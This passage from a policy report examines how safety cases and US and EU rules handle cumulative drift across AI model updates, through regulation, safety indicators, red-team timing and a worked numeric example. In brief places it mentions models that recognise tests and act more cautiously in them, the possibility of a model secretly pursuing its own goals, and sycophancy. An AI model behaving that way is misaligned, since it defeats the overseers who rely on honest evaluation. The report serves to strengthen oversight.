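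A developer who wants to keep comparing new models with A needs a working copy of the original A. In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so an updated A does not inherit the original's status. The benchmarks must be state of the art, so they will change over time, and the developer will need to run the original A on the new ones. The code requires developers to keep certain documents for ten years, but not to keep old models in working order.

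### The case for and against the exemption

The main argument for the exemption is that it avoids duplicated work. Samwald and colleagues want scrutiny to be proportionate to risk, and they say developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. They consider at least 20 business days (about four weeks) suitable for most model evaluations. GPT-6 Luna's two October updates came 15 and 22 days after the previous versions, so neither gap was long enough for a full round of outside testing.

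Outside evaluators are also short of time. Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. If evaluators do not have to examine every smaller or distilled model, they can spend longer on the ones that might be dangerous. Comparing a weaker model with a reference model is often sound, as when OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference for GPT-6 Luna.

The main argument against the exemption is that the developer decides whether its own model qualifies, using quick tests, and if it decides that the model does, the people most likely to find a mistake are no longer involved. The AI Office receives the developer's reasoning and could notice a chain of such decisions, but the public could not, because the exemption also covers the published summary.

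A second objection is that models on the market before the code came out can serve as references without ever having completed the code's assessment, much as companies could cite old hip implants that the FDA had never assessed. This loophole should matter less each year, since few new flagship models will score as low as a model from early 2025. It will remain useful mainly for small models, and a developer cannot use it if they know of a serious danger in the old model.

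On balance, the exemption is reasonable for a single step down from a fully assessed model, but much harder to defend for a long series of small steps up. The code would be safer if it explicitly required a reference model to have completed every part of the assessment itself.

### Substantial changes under American rules

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have laws that partly overlap with the EU code. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, all three have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The table compares the EU code with the California and New York laws and the accord.

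| Rule | Who decides that a change is substantial | Whether earlier small changes count |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, report updates | The developer, which must justify itself to the AI Office | Yes, on the best reading: all changes since the current report |
| EU code, similarly safe models | The developer | Unclear when the reference was itself exempt |
| SB 53 | The developer, by a method that large developers publish | Only if the developer's method counts them |
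| RAISE Act | The developer, unless a new state office makes a rule | As in California, unless the office makes a rule |
| White House accord | The published commitments name nobody | The published commitments do not mention updates |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

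The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description. One developer could compare each version with the last one covered by a transparency report, which would catch gradual change. Another could compare each version with the previous one and release ten small updates without a report. Either method would satisfy the wording of the law, though readers of the framework could see which one the developer had chosen.

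The same law counts small changes cumulatively when determining which models it covers, but not when determining whether a covered model needs a new report. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Suppose the original training took 96% of the threshold and each update takes another 1.5%. The third update brings the total to 100.5%, and the law begins to apply.

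Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must review their frameworks once a year and, if they make a material change, publish it with a justification within 30 days. A developer that loosened its definition of a substantial modification would therefore have to disclose and justify the change, whereas many past revisions of company policies went unexplained.

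Neither California's law nor New York's deals well with slow harm. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". The mental health crises that the New York Times found among ChatGPT users happened one at a time, so they would not meet this definition no matter how many there were.

### New York's power to make rules

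The bill from the New York State Senate (2026) copies much of California's wording, including "substantially modified" and the cumulative count of computing operations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

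The most important difference for updates is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could, for example, require developers to count all changes since their last transparency report, though the law does not oblige it to.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so a change to a model would not require early renewal.

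New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for breaking its own safety framework. A developer that promised to count small changes together could therefore be fined if it stopped doing so without revising the framework. This makes a vague promise safer for the developer than a precise one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, and that the new office has opened registration for large developers.

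### Auditors under the White House accord

California's lawmakers considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but removed the requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now promised the federal government something similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes their September agreement as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

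The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the White House published on 3 December:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

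The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the five items mentions updates. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time, have it examine one version of a model, and replace that version before the audit was complete.

An outside auditor could still help guard against cumulative drift if it came back regularly and kept its earlier results. Those results would give it a baseline that the developer could not change. The auditor could also check decisions that the EU code and the California and New York laws leave to the developer, such as whether a modification was substantial. Whether auditors do this will depend on their contracts and on the internal standards due in January.

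## Building a safety case that covers many versions

An auditor who returns after six months will probably find a different model. The safety case has to stay current and still show how much the model has changed since its last full examination. Researchers have published several designs for such safety cases, and many of the ideas come from the car industry, where manufacturers now send software updates to vehicles already on the road.

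### Claims that software can check

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and six co-authors proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI. Lee and colleagues describe the proposal as a management system that partly automates the revision of a safety case. Cârlan's team demonstrated it on an argument about cyberattacks. Its two main parts are checkable safety arguments, which link claims to the current state of the system, and safety performance indicators, which link claims to live measurements.

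Cârlan had already worked on checkable arguments for cars. Engineers usually write the claims in a safety case as free text, so only a person can tell whether a design change has made one of them false. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, in *Checkable Safety Cases*, replace some of this text with standard types of claim. Each claim is linked to an item in the engineers' own files, such as a hazard, a requirement or a component. In their example, a system that drives a car through intersections, the software responds to three kinds of change:

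- If an engineer deletes a requirement, the software warns that a claim now refers to something that no longer exists.
- If an engineer adds a requirement, the software warns that the safety case does not yet argue that the car meets it.
- If an engineer changes a requirement, for instance from medium-range to long-range sensing, the old test results count as outdated and the engineers have to produce new ones.

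Cârlan and colleagues flag only the claims that a particular type of change can affect, whereas an earlier method flagged every claim connected to a changed item. This saves work, but someone has to decide in advance which changes matter. Cârlan and colleagues concede that they can automate the checks only for some types of change, and that many companies keep the necessary documents as plain text in separate tools.

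Language models pose a harder problem, because retraining can affect almost any behaviour. A developer can still link each claim to the parts of the system it relies on, as in the table of updates in the first section. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes updates that need only a local check from those that invalidate several other claims. It concludes that researchers still have to develop principled rules for telling the two kinds apart.

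### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires such indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a measurement on the wrong side of the threshold means the claim is false. Meeting the threshold does not prove the claim true, because an indicator detects only some of the ways a claim can fail.

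Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators give earlier warning, such as unexpected activations of a car's backup system. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. For the chatbot in the first section, a lagging indicator could be the number of confirmed cases of it giving serious help with a weapon. A leading indicator could be the number of harmful answers the filter blocks. The model should have refused those requests itself, so a rise suggests it is refusing less reliably, even if the filter still protects the public.

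Suppose the developer sets a threshold of 30 blocked answers per 1,000 hostile requests, and an update raises the number to 31. The system would work as follows:

1. The software marks the claim "the model refuses harmful requests" as false.
2. It flags the claims that depend on refusals, up to the top claim that the chatbot is safe enough.
3. It leaves other claims alone, such as the one about what the model knows.
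4. Staff look for the cause and decide whether to repair the model, restrict its use or revise the safety case.

The top claim may survive if the filter is strong enough, but staff now have to show that it is.

UL 4600 requires companies to record which version of the product each measurement came from. When they assess an update, they must also consider whether the indicators need updating. Reviewing the indicators is sensible when the product gains a new function, but it also lets a developer loosen a threshold a little with every release, and the indicator then can't catch cumulative drift.

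### The continuous-evolution pattern

Lee and colleagues combine these ideas in a template for AI systems that change often, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." Four things support the claim:

- A formal procedure controls updates and rollbacks.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks, compared with the previous version or an alternative system.
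- The safety performance indicators stay within limits that the developer set in advance.
- An audit trail shows that someone rechecked and approved the safety case.

All the evidence carries a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions, so a reviewer can reconstruct what the developer tested and when.

Comparing each version with the previous one offers little protection against drift, as the ten-release example in the theory section showed. The indicators could stop a gradual decline, but only if their limits stay the same across updates, and the pattern does not specify whether they do.

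The 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed have similar gaps. At most 10% of them link claims to monitoring after release. Studies that rely on marginal claims often leave out a "failure budget", a stated limit on how much failure is acceptable.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from an absolute claim. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer claims that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of risk, T. To support the claim, the developer does three things:

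1. It pays a red team to get harmful answers out of the assistant and records how long this takes.
2. It asks experts how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, both without the assistant and with a version that never refuses.
3. It adjusts the second estimate for the extra time a novice would need to get past the safeguards.

The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference must stay below T. For example, a novice with an unrestricted assistant might have a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If beating the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 10% only after 60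 days, by which time many would have given up.

The developer also follows three policies. It tests the assistant before release, keeps the red team working afterwards, and corrects the deployment within a month if the risk is forecast to exceed T. The red team can use any jailbreaks that circulate online or on black markets. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed T, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. They acknowledge that the argument would not work for attacks that take only a few days.

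The limit T does not depend on how safe the last version was, so a series of small losses in safety cannot raise it. However, monitoring after release tracks the safeguards, not the model's abilities. An update that taught the assistant more biology would raise p(t) even if the safeguards were as hard to beat as before. The three policies do not specify when an updated model counts as a new assistant and must repeat the pre-release tests.

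The hypothetical developer also retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The safety case depends on this retraining to keep the safeguards effective. But the experiments on repeated fine-tuning suggest that daily retraining could weaken some behaviours while repairing others, and the red team might not test for the behaviours that got weaker.

### When evidence expires

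The developer also needs to decide how long each piece of evidence stays valid. Outside reviewers raised this problem with Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the argument depends on the model lacking some abilities that developers are trying to improve, such as awareness of its own situation. The reviewers wanted the safety case to explain which observations would make it invalid.

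Evidence also ages at different speeds. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies of AI models. When the studies appeared, the median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days, and 35 of the studies included a model family that already had a successor. Iacono recommends updating such studies claim by claim. Capability measurements can become outdated with the next major release, while refusal rates can change when the company changes the product or its rules. Findings about how people use AI often last longer.

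One researcher proposed this for academic papers, and nobody has tested it as a schedule for safety cases, but the principle still applies. A new model would make the chatbot's old biology score obsolete, but a study of how long novices persist with a difficult project might remain useful for years.

### Five updates to one chatbot

The example below is constructed from these parts, with invented numbers. It adds a fixed reference version and a limit on total loss, which the theory section derived from non-inferiority trials. The developer adopts six rules:

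- **Top claim:** for every 1,000 hostile biology requests, at most 2.5 harmful answers get past all the safeguards.
- **Reference version:** version 1, which has had a full assessment and lets 1.0 harmful answers through per 1,000 requests.
- **Test for each update:** the rate may rise by at most 0.5 over the previous version.
- **Total allowance:** the rate may rise by at most 1.0 over version 1, to 2.0. The remaining 0.5 is a safety margin for measurement error and new attacks.
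- **Expiry:** test scores lapse with every update. The red-team report lapses after six months or when half the total allowance is gone. Until then, the developer replays the red team's attacks on each new version.
- **Full reassessment:** the developer repeats the whole assessment when the allowance runs out, when the biology score passes 61, or after a year in any case, much as nuclear plants have periodic safety reviews.

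The number of harmful answers that get through is the number the model gives multiplied by the share the filter misses. For version 1, that is 20 × 5% = 1.0.

| Version | Harmful answers from the model, per 1,000 requests | Share the filter misses | Harmful answers that get through | Change from previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20 | 5.0% | 1.00 | – | – |
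| Update 1: friendlier tone | 24 | 5.0% | 1.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Update 2: web search | 28 | 5.0% | 1.40 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Update 3: better filter | 28 | 4.5% | 1.26 | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| Update 4: further post-training | 33 | 5.0% | 1.65 | +0.39 | +0.65 |
| Update 5: cheaper distilled model | 37 | 5.6% | 2.07 | +0.42 | +1.07 |

The first three updates pass easily. Update 4 also passes its own test, but it brings the total rise to 0.65, more than half the allowance. The red-team report lapses, and the developer needs a new one before release. The filter now blocks about 31 answers per 1,000 requests, up from 19 for version 1, so the indicator with a threshold of 30 also gives a warning.

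The safety case fails at update 5. The rise of 0.42 is within the limit for a single update, but the total of 1.07 exceeds the allowance. No update made the model give more than five extra harmful answers per 1,000 requests or raised the filter's miss rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. But twice as many harmful answers now get past the filter as at the start, because the increases in the model's harmful answers and the filter's miss rate multiply.

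A significance test on each update would not have caught this. If the developer tested every version on 50,000 requests, none of the five changes would be expected to be statistically significant, so every update would also pass the continuous-evolution pattern's comparison with the previous version. But the total rise since version 1 would be clear, with an expected z of about 4.3.

Update 5 still satisfies the top claim, since 2.07 is below 2.5, but the developer can no longer rely on the existing safety case to release it. One option is more safety training. If that reduced the model's harmful answers from 37 to 30 per 1,000, about 1.7 would get through and the developer could release the update.

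The developer could also do the full reassessment, but this would not create a new allowance. The top claim stays at 2.5, so with a margin of 0.5, a version at 2.07 has no room left for further drift. If each reassessed version got a fresh allowance of 1.0, the next limit would be 3.07, and drift would continue more slowly.

More precise tests could justify a smaller margin. At a rate of 2.0 per 1,000 requests, about 100 harmful answers would get through in a test of 50,000 requests, and chance could move that number by about 20 either way. Measurement error therefore takes up 0.4 of the 0.5 margin. A CUSUM chart would make better use of the same tests.

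### Objections and replies

One objection to a full review of every update is the amount of work involved. Six people spent about four person-months reviewing the Google DeepMind safety case, which covered one type of risk in one model. A developer with monthly releases could not commission such a review for every update. Iacono, writing about research papers, considers a full rerun after every release costly and often unnecessary.

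The method in the example takes less work because it reserves the most demanding assessments for when the total change is large. Over five updates, the developer ran automated tests five times, commissioned one new red-team report and needed one full reassessment. However, Lee and colleagues warn that live monitoring can produce more evidence than people can handle, that revising arguments automatically is complex, and that developers lack common standards for doing it. If a company lacks the resources to run even the automated tests every month, it has a reason to release updates less often.

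The method also depends heavily on those automated tests, which a model may learn to recognise. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may also select, summarise or produce the evidence, so quickly that people struggle to maintain the safety case by hand. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research shows why relying on AI tools for this is risky.

If the developer also ran every new test on the reference version, it could see whether the test had become easier. This would not expose a model that recognises tests, so the developer still needs a red team to look for failures without a script. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying red-team members for each success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company.

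Risks that nobody has thought of are harder to handle, because nobody can attach an indicator to them. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, none of its release tests measured sycophancy, so a dynamic safety case built on those tests would have raised no alarm. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-indicators", which monitor the indicators themselves. One records cases of serious harm that no lower-level indicator warned of. Another checks whether new alarms arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones.

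Meta-indicators help a company learn from surprises, but the first one works only after someone has noticed a harm that has already occurred. It would probably miss a slow harm such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. Full reassessments are a better defence if the reviewers start from possible harms rather than the list of existing claims.

Finally, software can keep every score and timestamp in a safety case current even if nobody has thought about the argument and it is wrong. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) supports safety cases but warns that they can degenerate into paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of "safety case shelf-ware" and criticises research on alignment safety cases for neglecting the rest of a system's life.

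A partial remedy is to let software mark a claim as unsupported but require a named person to restore it and explain why. That person would have to think about each flagged claim, but nobody would have to think about the others until the next full reassessment. The developer should therefore not postpone that reassessment just because all the indicators look good.

### Models that learn during use

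All these designs assume that a developer freezes a model, tests it and then releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which conversations with users change a model's weights. The model can then drift away from the version that evaluators tested without any new release. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is different because it leaves the weights unchanged. In January 2026, the initiative wrote that leading models did not yet learn continually at scale.

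Its main example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. It also learns more about attacks from conversations with security researchers, and it may learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. All of this can happen without a malicious user or a deliberate decision by the developer.

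A developer could still create versions to compare by saving a copy of the weights every night. The developer would test each copy with learning switched off, so that the model could not learn from the test, and compare the results with the reference version's. If the allowance for total change ran out, the developer would go back to the last acceptable copy. A limit on the change in a single night would be almost useless, because most nightly changes would be too small to measure.

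The initiative proposes something similar, which it calls "drift bounds". The model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and a larger change would trigger a new evaluation. The developer should measure that distance in behaviour, because the *Lost in Refusal* experiments showed that the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effects.

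This approach would become much harder if each customer's copy learned separately, because the developer might have thousands of different models to test. The initiative suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from those that produce safe behaviour, and keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned. It also hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are intact, which could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledges that none of these methods is fully developed.

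The daily retraining in Clymer and colleagues' example is already close to continual learning. A red team that spent a month attacking that assistant would face about 30 slightly different models.

### What developers already use

AI developers use several of these parts, but none is known to combine them in one safety case that covers a series of updates.

| Part | Known use by AI developers |
|---|---|
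| Published safety case | Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Regular assessment of absolute risk | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Comparison with a fully assessed version | Anthropic's policy until February 2026; OpenAI in some cases, such as GPT-6 Luna |
| Test thresholds set in advance | OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" for dangerous capabilities |
| Live monitoring that can lead to a rollback | OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025 |
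| Rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks | Anthropic has run such a programme |
| Total allowance for loss of safety | None known |
| Expiry rule for each piece of evidence | None known |
| Software that flags dependent claims | None known for language models; Cârlan and colleagues built a tool for cars |

The outside reviewers could not tell whether the Gemini safety case had influenced Google's decision to release the model or was only a research exercise. Google's safety framework allows the company to update its safety cases if monitoring after release shows a need, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for more detail about what would require an update.

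OpenAI's unpublished limit on further loss of monitorability comes closest to a cap on total change. The conditions that the EU code requires in a Model Report could make expiry rules more common. A developer could meet that requirement by listing, for each claim, the reference version, the largest acceptable total change and a deadline for reviewing the evidence again.
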